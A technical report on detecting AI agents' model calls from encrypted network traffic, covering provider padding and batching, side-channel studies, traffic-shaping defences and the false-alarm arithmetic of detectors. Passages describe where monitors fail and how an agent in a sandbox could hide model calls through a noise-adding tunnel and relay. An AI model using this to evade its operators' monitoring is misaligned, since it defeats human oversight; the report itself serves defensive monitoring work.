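Four classifiers caught nearly every attack on the website but none of the runs in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape its sandbox. Attacking a website sends unusual traffic to that website. Writing malicious code involves much the same calls to the model as writing any other code, and encryption hides the difference in content. An operator might therefore be able to detect that an agent called a model, but probably couldn't tell from the traffic what the call was for.

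Another of their experiments is more encouraging for presence detection. Eight of the classifiers identified which of five broad kinds of work an agent was doing. Compared with using all traffic, their accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points when they used only the agent's calls to its model, and fell by 4.3 points when they used everything except those calls. Model calls are therefore an informative part of an agent's traffic, but the experiment doesn't show that a classifier could pick them out unaided.

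Li and colleagues had to separate the model calls from all other traffic for this comparison, so their recordings could also be used to test presence detection directly. The model calls would be the positive examples, and the pages, files and other data that the same agents fetched would be the negative ones. Some labels would need care because Claude Code, one of the recorded agent programs, sends its web searches to the model's server, where they look like model calls. The researchers report no such test, and it would still need live logs, captions and the other lookalikes from outside the agents' traffic.

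## How providers pad and batch their streams

Several providers have started padding their streamed messages since 2024, in response to published attacks. Some providers batch, which means they put several tokens in each message. Batching was often already in place and probably began for other reasons.

### Strings of random length

Cloudflare introduced its padding in March 2024, after Weiss and colleagues told the company about the token-length attack. Its servers send JSON messages, so the engineers added a property called "p" to each message and filled it with a string of random length. Two messages from the company's sample stream look like this:

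`data: {"response":" a","p":"abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz012"}`

`data: {"response":" southern","p":"ab"}`

Without padding, each message would take 23 bytes plus its text, or 25 bytes for " a" and 32 for " southern". The new property takes seven bytes even when it is empty, and the strings inside it add 29 and 2 more:

" a": 23 + 2 + 7 + 29 = 61 bytes

" southern": 23 + 9 + 7 + 2 = 41 bytes

The shorter token now produces the longer message. Tokens of equal length can also produce messages of different sizes. In the same sample, " country" and " located" have eight characters each, but their messages are 53 and 73 bytes.

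Cloudflare's customers didn't have to change their software, because a client can read the text and ignore the extra property that holds the padding. The company applied the padding to Workers AI, which runs models on Cloudflare's own machines, and to AI Gateway, a proxy that forwards requests to other companies' models. AI Gateway pads every streamed answer that passes through it, so an operator may see padded messages from a model whose provider doesn't pad them.

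### Messages of equal size

OpenAI's *Streaming events*, a page of its API reference, describes a field called "obfuscation" that evens out the size of streamed messages. The API includes this field by default, but a client can turn it off by setting `include_obfuscation` to false. In the documentation for its Ruby library, OpenAI explains that the field holds random characters and adds a small overhead, and that customers who trust the network can switch it off to save bandwidth. *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a page about OpenAI's Java library, describes the same option and default for the Responses API, another OpenAI interface for generating text.

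A recorded stream shows what the field does. *complex_object_streaming.yaml* is a test file for a software library, and it contains a complete exchange with OpenAI's API from 8 November 2025. The client asked GPT-4o mini for facts about *The Lord of the Rings*, and the answer arrived as 43 tokens in 43 messages. The table compares two of them with the two Cloudflare messages, counting the closing line breaks but not the bytes that encryption adds:

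| Service | Text | Characters of text | Characters of padding | Message size |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cloudflare | " a" | 2 | 29 | 61 bytes |
| Cloudflare | " southern" | 9 | 2 | 41 bytes |
| OpenAI | "J" | 1 | 10 | 329 bytes |
| OpenAI | " Tolkien" | 8 | 3 | 329 bytes |

In all 43 of OpenAI's messages, the text and padding total 11 characters, counting the backslash that JSON places before a quotation mark, so an observer can't infer a token's length from the size of these messages. No token in the recording takes up more than nine characters, so the recording doesn't show what happens to one longer than 11. A second recording from the same day, *complex object streaming*, includes the padding field in a stream from GPT-5.

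McDonald and Bar Or describe OpenAI's padding as random in length, like Cloudflare's, but in the recording only its characters look random. The two measured the padding on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, however, and Microsoft's version may differ from OpenAI's.

Cloudflare's padding spreads the message sizes an observer sees over a wider range, while OpenAI's turns a narrow range of sizes into a long run of identical ones.

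A client can switch off the padding, so two programs that call the same OpenAI model can produce different size patterns. Because an agent or a relay can choose either setting, an operator's training recordings for a detector should include OpenAI streams with padding on and off.

### Which providers pad

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers of the Whisper Leak attack in June 2025 and delayed publication until November to give them time to respond. They write that they notified 28 providers. But 28 is also the number of models they tested, which came from only 11 companies, so it is unclear how many companies they contacted. Together with Cloudflare's earlier change, their record of who adopted a defence is:

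| Provider | Date | Change to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | March 2024 | Random-length string in a field called "p" |
| OpenAI | August 2025 | "obfuscation" field |
| xAI | August 2025 | Not described |
| Mistral | September 2025 | Field called "p" |
| Microsoft, for models hosted on Azure | October 2025 | "obfuscation" field, following OpenAI |

Other providers declined to make changes, giving various reasons, and several never answered repeated messages. McDonald and Bar Or don't name any of them.

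OpenAI's public code supports the August date. McDonald and Bar Or cite an update to OpenAI's Python library that also added GPT-5, and the full name of the GPT-5 version in the second recording includes the date 7 August 2025. McDonald and Bar Or are the only source for the other providers' months. Microsoft confirms in a November 2025 post that OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Azure had all deployed protections by then, but does not give the months.

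*NetEcho* reported in October 2025 that the chatbot websites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google batched and padded their answers, so that an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes. It also reported that the same companies' APIs grouped tokens but did not pad them. No later account of Anthropic's or Google's practice turned up. An operator can check either company's current practice by requesting a streamed answer and reading the messages at the client, where any padding field is visible.

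The patches that followed the attack by Weiss and colleagues may have covered only websites, not APIs, since McDonald and Bar Or could still exploit message sizes on OpenAI's API a year later. That would explain why OpenAI needed another fix in 2025.

*NetEcho* also states that, to the researchers' knowledge, only Cloudflare claimed to pad an API. This was out of date by publication, because OpenAI had added its padding field two months earlier. The researchers may have surveyed the services before August. The measurements they rebuilt from the APIs' text would also omit any padding the server sent, so their results for OpenAI's API are weak evidence about streams that use the new field.

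The websites may have changed again since then. The packets in Kitsul's 2026 recordings of ChatGPT were consistently below the maximum size, whereas a server that padded its messages to several thousand bytes would normally fill most of its packets.

A provider's padding also protects only the connection it is sent on. Many companies build a chatbot website on another company's API. Their server receives the padded stream, extracts the text and sends it to the user's browser in new messages. *NetEcho* found that common tools for building such websites, including Next.js and FastChat, don't support padding, so the connection to the browser is usually unprotected. An operator monitoring staff traffic to one of these websites may therefore see unpadded tokens even if the model's provider pads its API.

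### How many tokens share a message

To estimate how many tokens each service put in a message, McDonald and Bar Or assumed an average of 4.52 characters per token. Multiplying their estimates by the same number gives the approximate amount of text in each message:

| Service | Estimated tokens per message | Approximate characters of text |
|---|---:|---:|
| 21 of the 28 services | 1 | 5 |
| Amazon, Nova Lite | 2.2 | 10 |
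| Alibaba, Qwen2.5 Plus and Turbo | 4.4 | 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 27 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 80 |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 250 |

These are rough estimates. The average comes from two tokenizers, one from OpenAI and one from Google, so it may not fit Claude or Qwen well. The researchers also rounded any result between 0.75 and 1.25 to 1. All the recordings predate the 2025 fixes, and most of the models are now old. Even in the original data, the two generations of Google's Gemini differed by a factor of three, so the company alone is a poor guide to how many tokens its messages contain.

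Anthropic may have changed its format before these recordings. In 2024, Carlini and Nasr found that its server put each token in its own envelope, even when several tokens shared a packet. The estimate of six tokens per message suggests that by 2025 tokens also shared envelopes, although the two studies used different Claude models.

More recent figures are less complete. The OpenAI recording from November 2025 still has one token per message for GPT-4o mini. *NetEcho* groups the GPT, Claude and Gemini APIs together at about two tokens per packet but reports measurements only for GPT-4o, so its figure is not good evidence that Anthropic and Google had reduced their batches.

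In the most recent measurement, from October 2026, Bouazizi reported an average of 3.27 tokens per chunk but did not name the providers. The median gap between chunks was 0.116 ms, much too short for a large model to generate the next chunk's text. Many chunks must have reached the client almost together, probably because the server or the network held them back and delivered them as a group.

McDonald and Bar Or think providers probably adopted batching to reduce network messages or screen updates, rather than to protect privacy. *NetEcho* speculates that OpenAI's grouping was a simple countermeasure to the attack by Weiss and colleagues. The timing favours the first explanation, because OpenAI's API was already sending tokens in pairs when Weiss and colleagues tested it. *NetEcho* links DeepSeek's groups of one to three tokens to multi-token prediction, a technique that lets a model produce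 several tokens in one pass, so that grouping would come from how the model generates text.

If providers batch for performance, they may change their batch sizes whenever they change their models or servers, so a detector shouldn't rely on a particular number of messages per answer.

### What padding and batching cost

The main drawback of padding is the extra data. In the OpenAI recording, the padding field adds 19 to 27 bytes to each of the 43 messages, making them about 8% larger in total. Cloudflare's padding adds an average of 26 bytes per message in its sample stream, which almost doubles the size of the messages because they are so short. Whole packets grow by about 27%, assuming the 91-byte envelope from the original Portugal example. Neither method noticeably delays the text.

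Batching has the opposite effect. It saves data, because several tokens share one envelope, but the first token in each batch has to wait for the last. The table applies the message format from the OpenAI recording to the earlier example of a 220-token answer generated at 20 ms per token:

| Method | Messages | Total size | Longest wait for a finished token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One token per message, no padding | 220 | 67,200 bytes | None |
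| One token per message, padded | 220 | 72,400 bytes | None |
| Five tokens per message, no padding | 44 | 14,200 bytes | 80 ms |
| 55 tokens per message, no padding | 4 | 2,200 bytes | 1,080 ms |

Batching makes the text appear in jumps without delaying the end of the answer. An 80 ms wait is barely noticeable, but at 55 tokens per message the reader waits an extra second and then gets about 40 words at once. *NetEcho* argues that this limits how far providers can use batching as a defence. The jumps matter much less for an agent, which usually needs a complete answer or instruction before it can act.

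Grouping several complete messages into one packet saves less data than batching does, because the server saves only on the encryption and packet headers.

Padding can also cause compatibility problems. Many model services copy OpenAI's message format so that the same client software works with all of them, and *NetEcho* warns that a non-standard field could disrupt some of these clients. Cloudflare's customers didn't have to change anything when it added padding, which suggests that this is rarely a serious obstacle for APIs. Websites take more work because their developers often have to modify the software that passes text to the browser.

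McDonald and Bar Or simulated a third defence, packet injection, in which the server sends fake messages at random intervals among the real ones. This doesn't delay the real tokens, but it typically doubles or triples the volume of traffic. McDonald and Bar Or consider the increase acceptable because bandwidth is usually less of a constraint for providers than delay or computing power. Neither they nor Microsoft describe any provider adding fake messages.

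## How far padding and batching weaken detection

McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, batching and fake messages against their own topic classifier. On GPT-4o mini, each defence lowered the classifier's score by only three to five percentage points:

| Defence | Source of the recordings | AUPRC without | AUPRC with |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Random padding | Microsoft's live service, with padding on and off | 97.5% | 92.9% |
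| Five tokens per message | OpenAI's service, with batching simulated afterwards | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Fake messages | OpenAI's service, with fakes simulated afterwards | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The researchers chose GPT-4o mini for this comparison because it was highly vulnerable and the defences worked unusually badly on it. The classifier got clearly worse, and its gap to a perfect score roughly tripled in each test, but it still scored far above the 46% or so that random guessing would get on their usual mix of recordings. All these scores measure how well the classifier identifies the topic of an answer, not how well it detects that a model is answering.

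### How the tests worked

Only the padding test used a defence that a provider had deployed. McDonald and Bar Or recorded two new sets of traffic in parallel, one with padding and one without, and gave LightGBM both packet sizes and times. Recording in parallel was sensible because a change in the provider's servers would affect both sets equally.

The test is good evidence that padding makes topic inference harder, but weak evidence of how much harder. In the main experiment, the same classifier scored 91.3% on the same unpadded service with the same features. The scores on the two sets of unpadded recordings therefore differed by about six points, more than the difference padding made. The new recordings may have differed in number or mix of topics, which the paper doesn't describe.

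To test batching, McDonald and Bar Or took recorded answers and merged any packets that had arrived at the same moment. They then combined every five packets into one, adding up the sizes and the time gaps. Batches of five or more removed most of the risk, but detection weakened much less for GPT-4o mini than for most of the other models they tested. They don't know why GPT-4o mini was different. It is unclear which classifier they used, because the graph of these results has the LSTM in its title and LightGBM in its caption.

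Batching protected live services less reliably than the simulation suggests, and detection scores were high against Alibaba's Qwen models and Claude 3 Haiku. This may be because a real server doesn't always group tokens in fives. If the size of a batch depends on the text or on how quickly the model produced it, batch sizes carry information.

For the third defence, the simulation drew the time between fake messages at random, with an average of half the normal gap between messages, so it added about two fakes for every real message. It also drew their sizes at random to resemble the real ones. Where a service resends the whole answer so far, and its messages keep growing, each fake was slightly longer than the message before it. McDonald and Bar Or tested eight services this way, of which these are six:

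| Provider and model | Sizes only: without / with fakes | Times only: without / with fakes |
|---|---:|---:|
| xAI, Grok 3 mini | 90.0% / 72.1% | 70.4% / 66.7% |
| Microsoft, DeepSeek R1 | 87.8% / 70.8% | 63.7% / 60.9% |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 nano | 95.1% / 84.3% | 77.1% / 72.0% |
| Mistral Large | 95.3% / 88.6% | 64.4% / 64.6% |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | 98.2% / 93.8% | 79.6% / 75.9% |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.0% / 81.7% | 82.2% / 81.7% |

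Across all eight services, the fakes lowered the score by an average of 7.6 points for sizes and 3.4 points for times. McDonald and Bar Or report a reduction of three to eight points for times, but the scores for Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash barely changed. Gemini's result makes sense if the classifier relied mainly on the length of the answer. Fakes arrive at a steady average rate while the answer lasts, so a longer answer still produces more messages.

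Before adding any fake packets in this test, McDonald and Bar Or merged packets that arrived within five milliseconds of each other. In the main experiment, all three classifiers had scored at least 97.5% on Grok 3 mini using sizes alone, but after merging the score was 90.0%. For DeepSeek R1, the score fell from at least 95.5% to 87.8%. So merging nearly simultaneous packets probably lowered the score by several points on its own, without delaying the text by more than a few milliseconds. The fake packets, by contrast, doubled or tripled the traffic.

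### Why padding leaves a residue

Padding leaves the number and spacing of messages unchanged, so an observer can still count and time the tokens if each is sent in its own message.

Random padding doesn't fully hide sizes either, because its effect averages out. Suppose a server adds between 0 and 36 bytes to each message, with every length equally likely. This is close to the average in Cloudflare's sample stream. The standard deviation of the padding is

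√((37² − 1) / 12) ≈ 10.7 bytes

which is larger than most tokens, so a single message reveals almost nothing about its token. But the observer also knows that the padding averages 18 bytes. Over 300 messages, the uncertainty in the average falls to

10.7 / √300 ≈ 0.6 bytes

The observer can estimate the average token length to within about 0.6 bytes by subtracting 18 bytes and the envelope from the average message size. That is usually enough to distinguish an answer whose tokens average four characters from one whose tokens average six, although the observer can't see individual words. Random padding is therefore much better at preventing text recovery than at hiding broad differences between answers.

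When padding makes every message the same size, as in the OpenAI recording, averaging sizes doesn't help an observer, who would learn only the number of messages and their timing. The messages would be easier to count than when their sizes vary, because dividing the total size by the size of one message gives the exact number.

McDonald and Bar Or attribute their classifier's remaining success to timing and the overall distribution of sizes. They did not test sizes and times separately on the padded stream, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

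Random padding reduced accuracy far more when Wei and colleagues tested it against their speculative-decoding attack, which identifies which of 50 known questions was asked. With up to 48 bytes of padding per packet, accuracy fell almost to the 2% expected from random guessing for two of the three decoding methods tested. For the third, which takes its predicted tokens from a database of text, accuracy fell from 100% to 27%. This attack relied on packet sizes, so padding removed more of the information available to it than it did for the classifier in the Azure test, which also had packet times.

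They also considered padding the text in every packet to 1,024 bytes, enough for the largest group of tokens a pass might produce. This reduced accuracy to 2% but multiplied the amount of text and padding by 230. OpenAI's recorded messages also contained about 300 bytes besides the text, so the same padding would make whole messages a little over four times as large. An observer could still count one packet for every pass.

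Padding individual tokens is not enough when a server sends several in one packet. Wei and colleagues found that their attack remained more than 50% accurate after they padded every token to the same length, because a packet with three padded tokens is still larger than a packet with one.

### How little sequence batching leaves

Batching removes messages as well as detail. Take an answer of 600 tokens from a model that needs 30 ms for each, and group the tokens as McDonald and Bar Or estimated for four services in 2025:

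| Service | Tokens per message | Messages | Gap between messages | Sizes and gaps in total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 600 | 30 ms | 1,199 |
| Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 136 | 132 ms | 271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 34 | 531 ms | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 11 | 1,659 ms | 21 |

The last column counts the message sizes and time gaps a classifier can use. With one token per message it gets 600 sizes and 599 gaps, but with 55 tokens per message it gets 11 sizes and 10 gaps, too few to learn the timing of individual words.

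Batching also makes message sizes and the gaps between messages vary less, because long and short tokens cancel out within each batch, as do fast and slow model passes. Suppose token lengths are independent and average 4.5 characters, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The text in a one-token message then typically varies by more than half its average length, while a 55-token message holds about 250 characters, give or take 19, a variation of only 7%.

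The answer still takes about 18 seconds, and the total amount of text is unchanged. These coarse measurements can be informative. When Pouryousef and colleagues added up the packets from ten models answering the same prompt in one-second steps, the models still differed in how much they sent per second and how long they took. A provider that batches 33 tokens at 30 ms each would send about one message per second, so an observer might see similar differences.

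Experiments by Wei and colleagues support this limit. Combining the tokens from 20 passes into one message reduced accuracy for three decoding methods, but not to chance. The lowest accuracy they measured was 9.2% for one method, down from 65%; 11.2% for another, down from 49.2%; and 52% for the method that used a text database, down from 100%.

Small batches offer much less protection. *NetEcho* could still infer most topics when tokens were sent in pairs. The paper also lists padded services among those it could attack, but these results don't show how well padding works, because the researchers observed the unpadded connection between a website and its user.

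### Detecting a model behind the defences

None of these tests included connections without a model at the other end, so their consequences for presence detection are a matter of inference.

Padding should weaken presence detection less than it weakens topic inference. In the earlier Portugal example, packets ranged from 92 to 106 bytes. Adding Cloudflare's extra property and up to 36 bytes of padding would spread them over 99 to 149 bytes. They would still be small, number in the hundreds, and arrive one after another following a single upload. Padding to a uniform size could even make the stream stand out more, since few services send hundreds of messages of the same length.

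Heavy batching should weaken detection more. An answer sent as eleven messages over 17 seconds looks much like a dashboard refreshing or a few replies in a chat. A rule that splits traffic at silences of one second would also cut the answer into eleven pieces. Short answers are even harder to detect. Suppose an agent's model replies with a 40-token instruction to run a tool. At 4.4 tokens per message, the server sends about nine messages in roughly a second, which may be enough to recognize. At 55 tokens per message, it sends only one, and the exchange looks like any other request and reply.

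The effect of fake messages depends on when the server sends them. If it sends them only while the model is answering, an operator sees two or three times as many small messages, but the longer pattern is no less typical of a model. If the server also sends them between answers, it is harder to tell where each answer begins and ends, so the operator may be unable to judge one response at a time. The operator would still see a long-lived connection delivering small messages at an uneven pace.

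These expectations assume that the operator has trained the detector on traffic with the defence in place. A detector trained before the defence was added could fail even though the new traffic is just as easy to recognize. One relative measurement suggested for presence detection is the ratio of the median record size to the smallest. In the Portugal format, this ratio would be about 1.04 without padding, about 1.2 with random padding and exactly 1 with uniform padding. If the detector had learned that model streams fall between 1.02 and 1.1, either kind of padding would put a real stream outside that range. Decision trees with thresholds at particular byte counts are even more vulnerable, since padding can push every record past the threshold.

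Providers can also change their padding and batching without notice. An operator could catch such changes by making a test call to each major provider every day and checking that the detector raises an alarm. If the detector stops raising alarms, the operator can add fresh recordings of these calls to the next round of training.

A detector could be trained on simulated defences before real ones are deployed. The code that McDonald and Bar Or published includes their simulations, so an operator could add padding to existing recordings or combine messages in them, then train on both the altered copies and the originals. The batching simulation needs one correction first. It adds together whole packets, so five messages of 305 bytes become one of 1,525 bytes. A real server would normally put the five tokens in a single envelope, giving a message of around 320 bytes. This makes little difference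 for topic inference, because the extra envelopes add the same amount to every full batch, but a presence detector would be trained on messages nearly five times too large.

### Sending at a constant rate

A server can hide both the sizes and the timing of its messages by sending messages of equal size at equal intervals. It sends a dummy message when no text is ready and delays text that arrives too quickly. An observer then sees the same traffic for every answer.

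This defence uses a lot of data because the server must keep sending messages while the model is idle. A server that sent one 329-byte message every 30 ms, matching the padded OpenAI format and the pace of the 600-token answer above, would use about 11 kilobytes per second, or 39 megabytes per hour, for each open connection. If an agent received 20 such answers in an hour, the useful messages would take up about 4 megabytes and dummy messages would take up the rest. The server could save data by stopping between answers, but an observer would then see when each answer started and how long it lasted. A slower rate would also save data, but readers would wait longer for the text.

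In *NetShaper*, Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023) tested constant-rate sending on streamed video. They recorded the encrypted traffic of 40 videos, 100 times each, and trained a neural network to identify the video from that traffic. It was right about 99% of the time on ordinary streams and 2.5% of the time with constant-rate sending, the same as picking one of the 40 at random.

An operator might still recognize a connection that sends data at a constant rate. Equal-sized messages every 30 ms for an hour hide everything about the conversation, but the pattern is unusual. It would hide the use of a model only if other services on the network sent the same pattern, or if the model stream shared a connection with other traffic.

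### Adding noise to the traffic

NetShaper is a compromise between sending at a constant rate and leaving the traffic alone. It uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that an observer can learn little about which of two similar inputs produced an output. Sabzi and colleagues apply it to the amount of data sent in each short interval. A program at each end of the connection queues outgoing data. At the end of each interval, it adds a random number drawn from a bell curve to the queue's length in bytes, and sends that many bytes. If the total is more than the queue holds, the program fills the difference with dummy data, and if it is less, the remaining data waits.

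Here is an invented stream with intervals of 100 ms:

| Interval | New data | Data in queue | Noise | Bytes sent | Left waiting |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | +900 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 1,500 | −600 | 900 | 600 |
| 3 | 0 | 600 | +1,100 | 1,700 | 0 |

The model paused during the third interval, but the observer sees 1,700 bytes, more than in the second. The observer cannot tell the dummy data from real data because of the encryption.

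The strength of the guarantee depends on a number called ε. For any two streams that differ by no more than a chosen amount Δ within a set time window, and for any set R of possible outputs,

P(output in R | stream A) ≤ e^ε × P(output in R | stream B) + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 1, the observed traffic is at most about 2.7 times as likely under one stream as under the other, apart from that allowance. A smaller ε therefore gives better protection, but it needs more noise. For each interval, the standard deviation of the noise is

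σ = (Δ / ε) × √(2 ln(1.25 / δ))

In their analysis, Sabzi and colleagues set δ to one in a million, which makes this about 5.3 × Δ / ε.

The formula shows why hiding a model's presence costs so much more than hiding what it says. Take a model that sends a 305-byte message every 30 ms, or about 167 messages in five seconds. Two answers whose messages steadily differ by two bytes would differ by about 330 bytes over that time. An answer and silence would differ by about 51,000 bytes. With ε set to 1 for each one-second interval, the two goals require very different amounts of noise:

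| What the noise must hide | Δ over five seconds | Standard deviation of noise | Average dummy data per second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Which of the two answers the model is sending | 330 bytes | 1,800 bytes | 700 bytes |
| Whether the model is sending anything | 51,000 bytes | 270,000 bytes | 108,000 bytes |

The model sends about 10,000 bytes per second. Hiding the difference between the two answers would add around 7% to that. Hiding the model's presence would add more than ten times the real traffic, and the added traffic would have to continue even when the model was sending nothing. The noise would also be negative in about half of the intervals, usually by enough to stop all sending, so the text would often be delayed by a second or more.

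Protection also weakens as a stream gets longer, because each interval leaks a little more information. Sabzi and colleagues calculate that settings with an ε of 1 over five seconds of video have an ε of 8.9 over five minutes and 38.8 over an hour.

In tests by Sabzi and colleagues, much weaker settings were enough to defeat the classifiers. The neural network that had identified unshaped videos almost perfectly failed at values of ε up to about 1,000, though the researchers acknowledge that even 200 is too large for a meaningful mathematical guarantee. Raising ε from 1 to 200 reduced the standard deviation of the noise required for their video traffic from 18 megabytes per interval to less than 0.3 megabytes. A better classifier might still succeed at these weaker settings.

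In the NetShaper paper's comparison, the system's overhead was about a thousand times lower than that of constant-rate sending. The gap is partly due to the test setup, in which the constant-rate server continuously sent enough data for 1,000 users even when far fewer were connected. NetShaper's overhead per user also falls when several connections share one tunnel, because they share the same noise.

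The added delay depended mainly on the interval length. For small web replies, the average response time was 30 ms with 10 ms intervals and 77 ms with 100 ms intervals. A reader of streamed text would hardly notice either, although both tests ran on directly connected machines. Sabzi and colleagues tested video and web pages, not language models, so the delay for a real model service is unknown.

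NetShaper is not designed to hide what type of traffic a connection carries or which application produced it, although its designers believe they could adapt it to do so. It also needs software at both ends of its tunnel. An agent trying to hide a model call made from its sandbox would have to run one end inside the sandbox and find a relay that would run the other. The sandbox's operator might then be unable to recognize a model's answer in the traffic, but would still see a long-lived connection to an unfamiliar server, carrying bursts of random size at regular intervals.

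## Deciding when a connection deserves an alarm

Even a good presence detector raises mostly false alarms when model streams are rare enough. Suppose a company gateway carries 10,000 connections a day, of which five carry a streamed model response, and the detector catches 95% of those five. It then raises about 4.75 correct alarms a day, and its precision depends on how many false ones come with them:

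| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 100 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 83% |

The same calculation can be written as odds:

correct alarms : false alarms = (model streams / harmless connections) × (recall / false-positive rate)

At a 1% false-positive rate this gives 5/9,995 × 0.95/0.01 ≈ 0.048, or one correct alarm for every 21 false ones. The operator can often change the first fraction, which describes the traffic fed to the classifier, more easily than the second, which describes the classifier itself. If the operator can recognize 9,500 of the harmless connections by their destination and set them aside, 500 connections remain, including the five model streams. Precision at the same false-positive rate then rises from 4.5% to 49%.

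That estimate of the gain is somewhat optimistic, because the remaining connections go to unfamiliar services and the detector may do worse on them. At a 5% false-positive rate, only 16% of the alarms on those 500 connections would be correct.

How much precision the operator needs depends on what happens after an alarm. If checking an alarm takes 15 minutes and an undetected call loses the company ten hours of work on average, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real call exceeds 2.5%. Even 4.5% precision would then be enough, provided the company has the staff for 26 hours of checking a day. Automatically stopping an agent's work requires higher precision, because every false alarm would destroy something useful.

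An agent usually makes many calls, so the operator can also wait for several alarms from one machine. McDonald and Bar Or mention that an eavesdropper could gain confidence this way. If false alarms occurred independently 1% of the time, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. Waiting therefore helps rule out random false alarms, but a dashboard whose traffic resembles a model stream once will probably resemble one at every refresh.

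### A perfect score on a small test

The Whisper Leak results seem to be an exception to this arithmetic. McDonald and Bar Or projected how precise their topic classifiers would be in traffic with 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 services, they report 100% precision at 5%, 10% and 20% recall.

They do not state how many comparison recordings each test contained, but their table contains enough information to work it out. The calculations that follow are a check on their published figures and do not appear in their paper. At a ratio of 10,000 to 1,

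precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × false-positive rate)

For four services, the table gives a precision of 10.5% at 50% recall. That corresponds to one false alarm in about 2,343 comparison recordings:

0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000 / 2,343) ≈ 10.5%

A fifth of the 11,716 comparison questions is 2,343, which agrees with the size suggested by the weakest AUPRC scores. The 3.8% and 2.8% elsewhere in the same column are consistent with three and four false alarms, respectively. So "100% precision" almost certainly means the classifier raised no false alarms on roughly 2,343 recordings.

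A run of zero false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks. By the rule of three, a shortcut for the calculation that called for 30,000 harmless connections, no false alarms in n independent recordings puts a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the true rate. Here that is 3/2,343, or about 0.13%, and at that rate the precision at 20% recall would be

0.2 / (0.2 + 10,000 × 0.00128) ≈ 1.5%

The test is therefore compatible with any precision from 1.5% to 100%. In the table, a single recording is enough to lower precision for those four services from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall.

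The true rate may well be far below the limit. Eight services had no false alarms even at 50% recall, so they presumably had some margin at the stricter threshold for 20% recall. McDonald and Bar Or also ran five trials, which may have covered more of the comparison recordings. But even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on all 11,716, its precision at 20% recall could still be as low as 7%. Supporting a claim of 90% precision would take about 1.35 million comparison recordings, which one machine would need about 14 months to collect at the pace of the original experiment.

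McDonald and Bar Or warn that these projections extrapolate from their test set and should be read conservatively, but their abstract gives the 100% figure without that warning. The figure is also for inferring a conversation's topic, not for detecting whether a connection carries a language-model response.

### Programs that behave alike

More test data would narrow the uncertainty about a false-positive rate, but it wouldn't help with harmless traffic that looks the same as the target. Canale and Soulis make this problem the center of their case against detecting agents by behaviour alone. They divide what a detector can observe about a program into two parts. Behaviour, written β, includes the other programs it starts and the number, timing and volume of its connections. Identity, written ι, is any text that names the software or the remote service, such as a host name or an address range.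 Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if

β(a) = β(b) and ι(a) ≠ ι(b)

A detector that uses only β must classify both programs the same way. If a is an agent and b is an ordinary script, the detector either misses the agent or flags the script.

Canale and Soulis rightly call this statement trivial. How common twins and near-twins are matters more, and they are very common on a programmer's computer. Package installers, code editors and administrators' scripts can all keep a connection open and run commands, just as an agent does.

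To test this, they ran 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that were not agents, and nine harmless workloads five times each on one Windows laptop. Three of the harmless workloads ran the same scripts as three of the agents but connected to a package index, a software registry and Microsoft's Graph service instead of a model. Five more were ordinary programming tasks such as downloading and building software, and the last was a script that had inherited a setting pointing to a model service.

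One behavioural rule flagged any script interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and a command shell running beneath it. A broader rule flagged any program that met the same two conditions. Canale and Soulis compared both with a list of known agent program names and with their own tool, Agent Detector, which also checks which service a program is talking to:

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
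|---|---:|---:|
| List of program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural rule, interpreters only | 9 | 4 |
| Behavioural rule, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, along with a package installation. Agent Detector flagged none of them.

This is good evidence that a detector can tell otherwise identical programs apart if it knows the remote service, but weak evidence about Agent Detector's error rate. Although it raised no false alarms on nine workloads, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 28%. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the tool twice after seeing its mistakes on the same bench, and it detected two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. When they repeated the bench with administrator rights, the tool found 11 agents.

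The bench provides even less evidence about traffic analysis. Every five seconds, the synthetic agents contacted real model services with an invalid key, and the services returned an error message. No model generated a response, so there was no stream of small messages for a detector to recognize.

The twin argument applies to sizes and times in principle, since both belong to β. A server that sent messages of the same sizes at the same times as a model would be an exact twin, and no traffic classifier could distinguish the two. We don't yet know whether a live log or a captioning service comes close enough to matter, and only measurements can settle that.

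### Names, addresses and client software

Agent Detector runs on the laptop, where it can identify which program opened each connection. It identifies the remote service mainly by its address. A few providers publish address ranges reserved for their models, and Anthropic's range identified every connection to its service in the bench. For providers on shared networks, the tool checks the computer's record of recent DNS lookups, which translate names such as a website's into network addresses. Computers keep these answers only briefly.

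That record was the tool's main weakness. Canale and Soulis ran agents that each held one connection open for six minutes to OpenAI, Mistral, the reseller OpenRouter or the hosting company Groq. They scanned every 15 seconds and repeated the experiment three times. Although the agents stayed connected throughout, the tool could not identify the service in any scan after 295 seconds. OpenAI's DNS answers last at most a minute, and the tool could identify that service for 55 seconds at best. The next repetition gave it only ten seconds, and in the last one it never identified OpenAI. In production the tool scans once an hour, so it would usually miss an agent that keeps a connection open.

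A gateway can avoid this problem by logging each DNS lookup as it happens and attaching the name to the connection that follows, so that the label lasts as long as the connection. Shared addresses are still ambiguous. If a laptop has just looked up a model service and a news site that share an address, its next connection to that address could be to either.

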